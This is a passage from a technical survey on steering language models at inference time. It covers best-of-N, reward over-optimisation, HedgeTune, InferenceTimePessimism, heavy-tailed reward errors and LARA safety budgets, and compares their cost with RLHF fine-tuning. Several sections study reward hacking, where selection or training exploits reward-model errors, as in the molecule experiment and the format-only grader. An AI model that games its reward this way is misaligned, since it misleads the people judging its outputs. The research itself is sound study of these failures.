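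Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted new results well up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so their gold scores peaked higher. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from the reward, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

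Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same reward, so comparing two methods' divergence does not show which has optimised harder. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning stopped the process earlier but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

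The gold model is also a limitation. It may share mistakes with the proxies, since all of them are GPT-3 models. The experiment also cannot measure the gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement-learning formula on methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model. The formula fitted quality, as judged by GPT-4, well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Over-optimisation can therefore happen without an explicit reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove it.

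### How much search the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal curve with standard deviation s, and prove that

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2fM)))

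K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and f is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit holds even with a perfect reward, and caps improvement at 2 standard deviations at 2 nats and 4 at 8 nats. The second holds regardless of how much one searches, because M comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses.

Beyond the point where the two limits meet, more divergence adds risk without benefit. Doubling M raises the second limit's logarithm by at most 0.69, and doubling N raises the divergence of best-of-N by about the same amount. On this theory, a developer who doubles the preference data can at most double N. The paper's matching construction guarantees only that N can grow as the square root of M. Since f is unknown in practice, the result describes how N should grow with the data but does not give its value.

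Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the peak gold reward over values of N up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, the peak followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Log M reached 0.990, so these data hardly distinguish it from the predicted form, though the predicted form did slightly better for the larger proxies. Under either form, each further gain requires multiplying the data. The pattern was similar when the researchers reweighted responses by exp(β × reward) and when noise reversed a third of the preference labels.

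A more basic question is whether any amount of data is enough. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* answers it for rewards that mark an answer as good or bad. The learner is given a class of functions that contains the true reward, and training prompts with several sampled answers each and labels showing which are good.

If the frozen model writes good answers often enough, a moderate number of samples will include one, and the difficulty is picking it out. The paper proves that picking out a good answer is learnable exactly when a quantity called the alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the length of the longest list of prompts, with two answers each, such that for every way of labelling one answer in each pair as good, the class of reward functions contains one that fits the labels.

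If the class contains every possible function, there is no longest list, because labels on some answers give no information about the others. If the dimension is finite, the learner can train a model to compare two answers and run a tournament among the candidates. The training data needed may depend on the number of candidates. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is in the class, which nobody can guarantee for human preferences.

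### Finding the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues prove that the average true reward changes direction at most once as search becomes stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem assumes that the true reward is bounded and that stronger search always shifts probability toward higher scores, as it does in best-of-N.

The theorem is too broad as stated. Let u be the rank of an answer's score, from 0 to 1, and suppose its true quality is u − u¹⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰. Quality then rises with the score over most of the range, falls among high-scoring answers and rises again at the very top. The average of uᵏ under best-of-N is N/(N + k), so the average quality is

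N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 10) + 0.5 × N/(N + 100)

Expected quality is 0.41 at N = 1, 0.53 at N = 3, 0.31 at N = 50 and 0.46 at N = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion holds for best-of-N if quality changes direction at most once as the score's rank increases. This condition is plausible for many reward models, and it holds in the example with plain, good and flawed answers.

HedgeTune, the paper's tuning method, looks for the turning point:

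1. Collect a set of responses with both their proxy scores and their true rewards.
2. Replace each proxy score with its rank between 0 and 1.
3. Compute how the average true reward would change with a small increase in search strength.
4. Find the strength at which this change is zero.

For best-of-N, step 4 solves

average under best-of-N of [true reward × (1/N + log u)] = 0

With soft best-of-N, quality can peak only at a β where the true reward and the proxy score have zero covariance among the answers the method returns. If the covariance is positive, a larger β still helps, and if it is negative, β is already too large. Quality may change direction more than once as β increases, so plotting the whole curve from the same data is safer than relying on a single β that meets this condition.

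HedgeTune needs true rewards, but not access to the language model's probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting these rewards once, from a stronger reward model or a language-model judge that is too expensive for everyday use. The set must be large enough to contain the rare answers that cause the decline. In the example with three kinds of answer, a random set of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no flawed ones, in which case more search would always appear to help.

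Best-of-Poisson is convenient for HedgeTune to tune because the mean μ of its Poisson draw can be any positive number, whereas N must be a whole number. The density of the winner's rank u is (1 + μu) × exp(μ(u − 1)), which is close to the exponential curve produced by tilting by rank. This explains why the method is nearly optimal, but a distribution tilted by rank can differ from one tilted by the raw score.

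In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top-scoring ones. When the top 5% were affected, well-tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 samples onward. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxies on labels from a larger reward model, in some runs with 25% of the labels wrong. Tuning found the peak in true reward where there was one. Some proxies conflicted with the true reward throughout, and for these the best choice was β = 0, which ignores the proxy.

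### Calibrating several scorers together

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend this kind of tuning. They also adjust how much the frozen model's own probabilities count, by sampling from a distribution proportional to

p(y | x)ᵅ × exp(β × r(x, y))

An α above 1 favours the answers to which the frozen model already assigns the highest probability. β can be negative, which is useful if the reward model is wrong more often than chance. Several models can be combined in the same way, each with its own weight. Gradient ascent sets the weights to maximise the true reward on a small calibration set.

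The first test used multiple-choice science questions and the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5, which answered 63.4% correctly by sampling and 66.1% by taking its most probable answer. The reward model was artificial, so the researchers could set its accuracy. After calibration on 200 questions, combining LLaVA with the reward model generally did at least as well as the better of the two alone. If α is fixed and β can't be negative, the method is essentially HedgeTune, and it only matches the frozen model's performance when the reward is unreliable.

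The second test combined four small language models on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. One model wrote up to 200 candidate solutions, and each of the four scored every candidate by the probability it assigned to it. The test used 200 problems for calibration. The table shows accuracy on the other 1,119, averaged over different numbers of candidates.

| Model writing the candidates | Single sample | Best-of-N, best uncalibrated score | Calibrated, highest score |
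|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Calibration adds one to three points for the three weaker models and nothing for the strongest. The calibrated weights for Gemma and Qwen2 depend mostly on Phi's scores. Anyone who can run Phi on 200 candidates could instead use it to generate one answer and get 81.5%, so the practical benefit here is small.

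The paper also explains that adding scorers helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose each scorer answers a yes-or-no question correctly 84% of the time, with normally distributed scores. Four scorers together reach 98% if their errors are independent, but only 90% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of scorers gets past 92%.

### Coverage and the size of the reward's errors

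Tuning finds the best setting for a given method. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any method could do with a given frozen model and a given reward model. They compare it with a better model g, and their answer depends on two numbers:

C = average under g of g(y | x) / p(y | x)

ε² = average under p of (score − true reward)²

C is the coverage coefficient. If g produces only good answers, in the same proportions as the frozen model, C is one divided by the frozen model's probability of a good answer. In the example with three kinds of answer, C is 10 and ε is 0.11. Most of ε² comes from the flawed answers, although they make up only 1% of the samples.

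Regret is the average true reward of g minus that of the steering method. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case in which

regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × ε²)

With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.25, a quarter of the whole scale if rewards run from 0 to 1. No amount of computation reduces it, because a small average error can come from large errors on a few outputs. If the reward model is wrong by a full point on 1% of the frozen model's outputs and exactly right on the rest, ε is 0.1, and the best answers may be in that 1%. The bound describes the worst case, so a particular reward model may do much better.

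Best-of-N can do worse than this limit. If rewards run from 0 to 1, its regret is at most, up to a constant factor,

C × log(1/ε) / N + √N × ε

The first term falls as N grows because good answers become more likely to appear among the samples. The second term rises because best-of-N can make any output up to N times as probable, including outputs that the reward model overrates. The best N balances these two effects. At that N, the guaranteed regret shrinks only as ε to the power of two thirds. Making the reward model's errors 1,000 times smaller reduces the guaranteed regret about 100-fold, while the lower bound falls 1,000-fold. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N performs this poorly.

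### How InferenceTimePessimism avoids the decline

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much the reward can raise any output's probability:

1. Draw N responses from the frozen model and score them.
2. Give each response the weight max(0, β × (score − λ)), with the cutoff λ chosen so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through a set of responses in random order and accept each with probability proportional to its weight.
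4. Return the first one accepted. If there is none, return an ordinary sample.

The weights increase linearly with the score, whereas the reward-tilted distribution's weights increase exponentially. No response's probability can increase by more than roughly β times the range of the reward, however large N is. Extra samples only bring the output closer to a fixed target distribution.

In the example with three kinds of answer and β = 50, the cutoff is 0.63. The method returns a good answer 86% of the time and a flawed one 14% of the time, for an average quality of 0.86. Best-of-N can reach at most 0.77, and the reward-tilted distribution at most 0.71. β still has to be chosen well, because at β = 500 flawed answers make up more than half the output.

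The target distribution maximises average reward minus (1/β) × (C − 1)/2, where C is now the coverage coefficient of the steered distribution. This penalty suits the problem because the average error under any distribution is at most √(C × ε²). With the best β, the regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. That β is about √C/ε, which nobody knows in advance, so it still has to be found by experiment.

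Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K with four reward models. With the weakest, OASST, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy kept rising. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the unsteered Phi-3-Mini model, with a budget of 8,192 samples.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
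| Gemma (2B) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama (3B) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM (7B) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The difference is clear only with OASST, where best-of-N made the model worse. The other differences are about as large as their margins of error. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose its best β but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They expected little difference between the two methods on tasks with only right and wrong answers, where their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal.

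### A kinder verdict on best-of-N

In their reply to Huang and colleagues, from March 2026, Sriraman and Block judge methods by win rate against an ordinary sample, as described earlier. They also measure the reward model's error differently, by how often it misjudges which of two ordinary samples is better. Call this number e. The regret in win rate for best-of-N is then at most, up to a constant factor,

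N × e × log(1/e) + shortfall

The shortfall is the part of the better model's probability that exceeds the frozen model's by too much for N samples to reach. No method can improve on the best version of this bound by more than a logarithmic factor.

The two conclusions differ because a win rate ignores how much better one answer is than another. Huang and colleagues' bad cases for best-of-N involve rare answers with unusually high true rewards. Missing such an answer lowers the average reward a lot but loses at most one comparison. Win rate is less suitable for safety than for chat or creative writing, because it counts a disastrous reply as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one.

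Sriraman and Block propose a simpler remedy than InferenceTimePessimism for the decline at large N. Their method draws N answers and returns a random one from the top 1/M by score. With M = 10 in the three-answer example, nine tenths of that top group are good, so the average quality approaches 0.90 as N grows. With M = 100, every answer in the group is flawed, so M needs tuning just as N does. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a decline at large N is not a concern. They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can be far worse than their method by win rate.

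### When a limit on KL divergence fails

The standard protection against over-optimisation is to keep the steered distribution close to the frozen model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates an output by more than T is 1/T². An error above one million then has probability 10⁻¹² under the frozen model. A steered model that produces such outputs once in 1,000 times gains at least 1,000 in average reward. Its KL divergence is about

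0.001 × log(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) = 0.02 nats

If the reward model mistakenly gives one output in 1,000 a very high score and the other 999 are unchanged, the average reward rises but the text is no better than before. This change adds little to a KL penalty, and a larger error would give an even higher reward for the same divergence. The reward-tilted distribution does not exist in this case, because the average of exp(β × reward) is infinite for every positive β.

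If the chance of an error above T fell as exp(−T), the same change would require a KL divergence of about 1,000 nats, and a strong enough penalty would prevent it. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, loosening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high rewards but are no better than the frozen model.

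The winner's curse does more damage when errors are heavy-tailed and quality is light-tailed. As N grows, the best-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be the one with the most extreme error, and its quality falls back to the average, whereas it would keep improving if the errors were normally distributed.

Kwa and colleagues searched for inputs with extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. They caution that future rewards may be heavy-tailed, since such quantities are common in the real world. A CLIP score's errors are bounded because a cosine never exceeds 1. Bounded errors rule out this particular failure, but best-of-256 still returns a flawed answer 92% of the time in the three-answer example, where no error exceeds 0.9.

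## How steering compares with RLHF-style fine-tuning

Steering and RLHF-style fine-tuning can optimize the same objective with the same reward model, and a flawed reward model can make the answers worse in both cases. Fine-tuning does a large computation once and stores the result in the language model's weights. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a smaller computation to every answer. This difference affects how much compute each method uses, how easily the reward model can be changed, and how long its influence lasts.

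### Head-to-head tests

A fair test of quality must use a measure other than the reward that guided either method. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports runs in which a small model was trained on grade-school mathematics with a reward that checked only the format of the answer. When the evaluation reused this reward, the reported accuracy stayed near 100% at all 80 training steps, although it measured only formatting.

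*LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared five steering methods with DPO on 300 dialogue prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4o, which was not used in the steering or the training, judged the answers in pairs. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

| Steering method | Score against DPO |
|---|---|
| ARGS | 26.2% |
| Transfer-Q | 33.4% |
| CARDS | 41.6% |
| GenARM | 52.3% |
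| LLMdoctor | 61.0% |

ARGS applies a full-text reward model to fragments, while GenARM and LLMdoctor train a guide to score individual tokens. LLMdoctor gets its training signal from the frozen model, which computes the probability of each token in a labelled answer twice, once with an instruction to be helpful and once with an instruction to leave out important information. Tokens whose probability differs strongly between the two get a positive reward in preferred answers and a negative one in rejected answers. The other tokens get zero. This avoids spreading one score for the whole answer over words such as "and" or "the", which have little to do with the answer's quality.

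A small guide can also steer a much larger model. With a 7-billion-parameter guide, a frozen 70-billion-parameter model beat a common reference model in 82.5% of comparisons, after a correction for answer length. This was practically equal to the 82.0% the same model scored after DPO.

Selection among complete answers has also performed about as well as DPO. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) drew 64 answers per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They replaced the usual reward model with one that compares two answers and estimates how often people would prefer the first. Unlike a model that gives each answer a single score, this one can represent circular preferences, where most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

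Best-of-Nash compares all 2,016 pairs of answers and finds a mixture that no single answer beats more than half the time. It then draws its final answer from that mixture. In the circular example, if each preference is equally strong, A, B and C each have a one-third chance of being drawn.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another outside model, judged each output against a reference answer. On summaries, steering raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.5%, about the same as for a DPO-trained version of the model. With only 100 prompts, these figures have a standard error of more than four percentage points. The comparison may favour steering because the DPO model had trained on general instructions, not on this summarisation data. Hosseini and colleagues left out the comparison on the other two datasets because the DPO model had trained on them.

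Reinforcement learning is harder for steering to match. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* compared several steering methods with Safe RLHF, which trains a model to be helpful while limiting harm. On 1,024 prompts with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, both when GPT-4o-mini judged the responses and when two scoring models that had not guided the steering did. Best-of-20 came closest among the steering methods and was roughly level with SafeDPO, a safety-focused form of DPO. The scoring models rated the three token-level methods (ARGS, PARGS and Controlled Decoding) as less helpful than the unsteered model.

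These results fit the earlier ones. PARGS came close to PPO on summaries but lost to DPO on dialogue, and Wang and colleagues closed part of the gap between base and post-trained models. The best steering methods can match DPO, but there is little independent evidence that they match well-tuned reinforcement learning. The developers of the steering methods ran most of the tests that favour steering, and they trained or chose the competing models themselves.

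### When training pays for itself

Fine-tuning becomes cheaper than steering after a certain number of answers:

break-even number = cost of training / extra cost of steering each answer

*ML-Agent* (2025) applies the same formula to a 7-billion-parameter agent for machine-learning engineering. Preparing the agent cost $323, including collecting examples, supervised training and reinforcement learning. The savings over prompting other models typically covered that cost within a few thousand runs.

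The break-even point can come much sooner if steering is slow. *HyperAlign* (2026) reports that one method of steering an image generator with gradients took 66 hours for 1,000 prompts. HyperAlign trains a network to replace that optimisation with a single pass, and took 8.83 hours, including 8 hours of training. That is about 238 seconds per prompt for steering and 3 seconds for the trained network, so the time saved exceeded the training time after about 123 prompts.

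For a language model, let one unit be the computation needed to generate an ordinary answer, and assume the following:

- Reinforcement learning uses 1 million sampled answers.
- Each of them costs 5 units: 1 to generate it, 3 for the forward and backward passes of training, and 1 to run the original model for the KL penalty. Training therefore costs 5 million units.
- The reward model is a twentieth of the language model's size, so scoring a complete answer costs 0.05 units. This is small enough to ignore in the cost of training.
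- The reward models and guides already exist, and the prompts are short.

After training, a fine-tuned model takes 1 unit of compute per answer. The table compares this with four ways of steering. The two guides each score the whole vocabulary in one pass per token, as LLMdoctor's guide does.

| Steering method | Units per answer | Break-even number | Time at 1,000 answers a day | Time at 1 million answers a day |
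|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16.8 | 316,000 | 10 months | 8 hours |
| Best-of-4 | 4.2 | 1.6 million | 4.3 years | 1.6 days |
| Guide as large as the language model | 2 | 5 million | 14 years | 5 days |
| Guide a tenth of that size | 1.1 | 50 million | 137 years | 50 days |

A service with little traffic may never answer enough queries for fine-tuning to save as much compute as training used, while a popular one can reach that point within hours or weeks. Fine-tuning takes longer to break even when the reward model is small. If the reward model were as large as the language model, best-of-16 would use 32 units of compute per answer and training would use 6 million, so fine-tuning would break even after 194,000 answers.

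The number of calls to the reward model also affects efficiency. PARGS, for example, makes ten for every token. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) identifies these calls as the main cause of inefficiency in steering. Its method instead aligns a small draft model with the preferences, and this model proposes tokens for the large model to check.

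DPO reduces training compute because it needs no new samples. With 100,000 existing preference pairs, it processes 200,000 answers at about 4 units each, or 800,000 units in total. Including training, it would use less compute than best-of-16 once the model had generated 51,000 answers.

Frequent changes to the reward favor steering, because each change requires a new fine-tuning run. If the reward changes every month and the model gives 1,000 answers a day, best-of-16 adds 474,000 units a month, less than a tenth of what retraining by reinforcement learning requires. At a million answers a day, it adds 474 million units a month, about 95 times what retraining requires.

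The example counts only arithmetic operations, not the full cost. Generating text one token at a time uses processors less efficiently than training does, and collecting human preferences can be expensive for both approaches. Users may also care more about waiting time than total computation. Best-of-16 can generate its samples in parallel, so with enough hardware it need not take 16 times as long as generating one.

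### Setting the balance between helpfulness and harm

A steered model can serve users who want different things. An operator with two rewards can tilt the model's distribution by exp(β₁ × r₁ + β₂ × r₂) and change either coefficient for the next request. Shen and colleagues did this with separate guides for helpfulness and harmlessness. A fine-tuned model has a single balance between the rewards built into its parameters, and changing it normally requires more training.

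Someone still has to choose the weights. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues introduced in July 2026, derives them from a safety budget. A reward model gives each reply a helpfulness score r, and a cost model gives it a harmfulness score c. The aim is the usual one, a high average reward with a small KL divergence, with the added condition that the average cost must not exceed the budget. LARA turns this into a single score:

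r − λ × c

The number λ sets how much helpfulness the system gives up to avoid one unit of harm. LARA finds it as follows:

1. Sample 20 replies to each of 2,000 prompts from the frozen model, and compute r and c for each reply.
2. Choose a trial value of λ and weight each reply by exp(β × (r − λ × c)).
3. Compute the average cost with these weights.
4. Raise λ if the cost is over the budget, lower it if the cost is under, and repeat.

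The search works because the average cost under the tilted distribution never rises as λ increases. It falls at a rate of β times the variance of the cost among the replies to each prompt, averaged over prompts.

Suppose a frozen model can give three replies to a risky question. A full answer with dangerous details has probability 0.5, reward 2 and cost 2. A careful partial answer has probability 0.3, reward 1 and cost −1. A refusal has probability 0.2, reward 0 and cost −2. With β = 1, tilting gives these results:

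| λ | Dangerous answer | Careful answer | Refusal | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 1.74 | 1.31 |
| 0.532 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.77 | −0.99 |

If the budget is zero, λ should be 0.532, the smallest value that stays within the budget, because raising it further gives up helpfulness unnecessarily. At that value, the system still gives the dangerous answer 39% of the time, because careful answers and refusals offset its cost in the average. Limiting average harm therefore does not rule out a severe failure. Safe RLHF has the same weakness, since it also limits the average.

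Chittepu and colleagues tried several budgets with best-of-20 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Lower costs are safer.

| Budget | λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none works | |

The loosest budget needs no penalty, because selecting for helpfulness alone already meets it. Tightening the budget from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplies λ by ten. No value of λ reaches −5.00, because the frozen model doesn't produce enough replies with such low costs.

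The theory behind λ applies to tilted distributions over complete replies. Best-of-N only approximates these, though it met every achievable budget in the table. Chittepu and colleagues describe λ as a heuristic for token-level steering. They recommend using at least as many samples in best-of-N as in the calibration, because λ would otherwise be too large.

It is less clear how much readers would notice the effect of λ. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-20 barely changed with λ, whereas scores from the separate reward and cost models differed clearly. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini treating helpfulness and harmlessness as nearly the same quality. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. This is plausible, but λ may also change features of the text that affect the models' scores more than people's judgments. Human ratings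 would help settle the question.

LARA and Safe RLHF both require training a reward model and a cost model. Safe RLHF also needs a reinforcement-learning run for each new budget, while LARA can reuse its stored scores. Repeating LARA's search 10,000 times on resampled data took about two minutes.

### Preparing a model for rewards it has not seen

Training can also prepare a model for rewards that its developer has not yet chosen. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, did this for a language model that writes molecules as strings of characters. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens, in which each molecule followed a list of its properties, such as weight and solubility. They randomly left out some or all of the properties during training, so the model learned to write molecules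 with or without specified properties.

A chemist can then supply any formula that scores a set of properties. The method samples several sets z from real molecules, standardises their rewards to r̂(z), and scores each next token v:

score(v) = log p(v) + β × average over z of [ r̂(z) × (log p(v | z) − log p(v)) ]

Suppose there are two sets of properties, a good one with a standardised reward of 1 and a bad one with −1. A token has probability 0.2 with no properties specified, 0.4 with the good set and 0.1 with the bad set. The average in the formula is then log 2, so β = 1 doubles the token's weight and β = 2 quadruples it. The same network acts as both language model and guide, and changing the reward changes only the values of r̂.

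Peysakhovich and Berman compared guidance with reinforcement learning on 24 reward formulas, tuning the reinforcement learning settings separately for each formula. Guidance achieved gains comparable to many steps of reinforcement learning and kept the molecules diverse. The methods were scored on the same reward they optimized, but software computed the molecules' properties directly, which avoids the errors of a learned reward model. For several formulas, reinforcement learning exceeded the estimated maximum reward by producing valid molecules unlike any in the training data. Peysakhovich and Berman leave open whether this counts as reward hacking.

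With eight sets of properties, each token takes nine passes through the network, so the model was fine-tuned for rewards that would stay in use. Training it to imitate its own guided probabilities for 50 steps made the ordinary reinforcement learning that followed converge much faster.

### Access to the model and lasting effects

The choice between steering and fine-tuning may depend on what the model's owner allows. The table lists what each method requires from the language model.

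| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Complete outputs |
| Rewriting endings | The ability to continue a given partial answer |
| Token-level steering | Next-token probabilities and control over the choice of token |
| Steering hidden states | Access to the network's internal activations |
| RLHF-style fine-tuning | The weights, or a fine-tuning service run by the owner |

Many of the strongest models are available only through commercial interfaces, which is a main reason Hosseini and colleagues study methods that need only complete outputs. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) develops a way to choose N from sampled outputs, so that choice doesn't require more access to the model either. Commercial models have usually had RLHF-style training already, so a customer who steers one is adding to fine-tuning rather than replacing it.

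Steering leaves the original model unchanged, so an operator can switch off a faulty reward model and at once restore the earlier behaviour exactly. The operator can also use one copy of the weights with different rewards for different customers. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters offers some of the same convenience, because removing the adapter also restores the original model.

The drawback of steering is that it leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so its effect is lost when someone runs the model without the reward model. Suppose a developer uses a reward model to make a raw language model refuse dangerous requests, then publishes the language model's weights. Anyone who downloads them gets the raw model, without the added refusals. On a hosted service, steering lasts as long as the operator keeps it running. Fine-tuned behaviour stays in the published weights, although further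 training can weaken or remove it.

Replacing the language model means fine-tuning again, but a reward model that scores complete text can often be reused. Hosseini and colleagues used the same preference model with three language models from different families. The steering settings may not carry over, though, since some of them, such as LARA's λ, depend on which replies the frozen model tends to produce.

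### Training a model on its own best answers

A developer can avoid the extra computation of running best-of-N on every query by training the model to imitate its results. The model writes N answers to each training prompt, the reward model picks the best, and ordinary supervised training makes the chosen answers more probable. If the imitation were perfect, a single sample from the trained model would be as good as best-of-N from the original.

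Under the assumptions of the cost example, running best-of-16 on 100,000 prompts takes 1.68 million units, and training on the winning answers takes another 0.3 million. Once the fine-tuned model has produced about 125,000 answers, this approach has used fewer units in total than running best-of-16 for each of those answers.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this method rejection sampling, though it differs from the exact sampling algorithm of the same name. The book reports that many language models have used it, including Meta's Llama 2 (2023). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also mentions that best-of-N played a role in Llama 2's development. Best-of-N can therefore shape a commercial model even if users receive only one sample. Huang and colleagues describe best-of-N as perhaps the most widely used way to align a model at inference time, and cite four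 papers from 2024 that train a model to reproduce the results of such procedures.

Imitation can be much weaker than reinforcement learning. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared one round of imitation with GRPO on the same prompts. When the model always took the most probable token, GRPO improved on the original model's accuracy, but none of the nine imitation settings did. GRPO also raised the accuracy of a single random sample from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%, depending on the training prompts. As in the experiment by Yue and colleagues, GRPO did not extend the range of problems the model could solve.

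One likely reason is that imitation trains only on the winning answers, while GRPO also makes bad answers less probable. GRPO also keeps drawing new answers from the improving model, whereas one round of imitation uses only the original model's answers. Several rounds of imitation might therefore do better. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes such a cycle, in which a model generates data, selects the best, trains on it and refines its answers at run time.

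### Guiding a model that has already been fine-tuned

Steering can also start from a fine-tuned model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that best-of-N works with models trained by PPO or DPO and needs no further training, but warns that selection can worsen reward hacking. If the same reward model guides both training and selection, selection favours answers that exploit the reward model's errors in ways the fine-tuned model has already learned. Fine-tuning can also reduce the variety of answers to select from. Shen and colleagues found that DPO's answers were less diverse than those of any steering method they compared.

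*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) steers a DPO-trained model without a separate reward model. DPO ideally produces the reward-tilted distribution, so dividing the fine-tuned model's probabilities by the original model's cancels the original model's contribution and leaves an estimate of the reward. At each position, the method picks the token with the highest ratio, considering only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the fine-tuned model's most probable token.

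For the unfinished caption "Two dogs chase a", suppose that DPO has produced the same probabilities as token-level steering did earlier:

| Candidate | Original probability | Fine-tuned probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ball | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| cat | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| frisbee | 0.1 | 0.36 | 3.6 |

The fine-tuned model still gives "ball" the highest probability, because the original model rated it much more probable than the alternatives. The ratio selects "frisbee", whose probability training raised by the largest factor among the words that pass the limit on improbable tokens. Without that limit, a nonsense word whose probability had risen from 0.00001 to 0.0001 would have a ratio of 10 and be selected instead.

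In a study with 40 human raters and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, raters preferred this method to ordinary decoding from the DPO model 58.7% of the time. If the study's 502 judgments were evenly divided among its four comparisons, that lead is only about twice its standard error. The advantage was larger when GPT-4-turbo judged answers from OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after DPO. GPT-4-turbo chose the guided answers 71.5% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 75.2% with 13 billion.

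The ranking of methods also depends on the judge. An outside reward model ranked best-of-2 from the DPO model above ordinary decoding from the same model, but human raters put best-of-2 last of the five methods, below even the model before DPO.

The ratio method needs both versions of the model and two passes per token. Results with PPO-trained models were mixed. Berdoz and colleagues also trained on the method's outputs. They took a model trained on a tenth of a preference dataset, labelled its guided answers as preferred and its ordinary samples as rejected, and ran DPO again. Without guidance at run time, the resulting model nearly matched one trained on the full dataset.

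Training can also take later selection into account. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, derive training losses for the procedure that will choose the final answer, instead of for a single sample. Suppose a perfect checker chooses among eight answers, each correct with probability p. The chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)⁸, so a small increase in p raises it by that increase multiplied by 8 × (1 − p)⁷. This factor is 5.6 at p = 0.05 but only 0.06 at p = 0.5. Training for best-of-8 should therefore concentrate on problems the model rarely solves, since selection usually already finds a correct answer to those it solves half the time.
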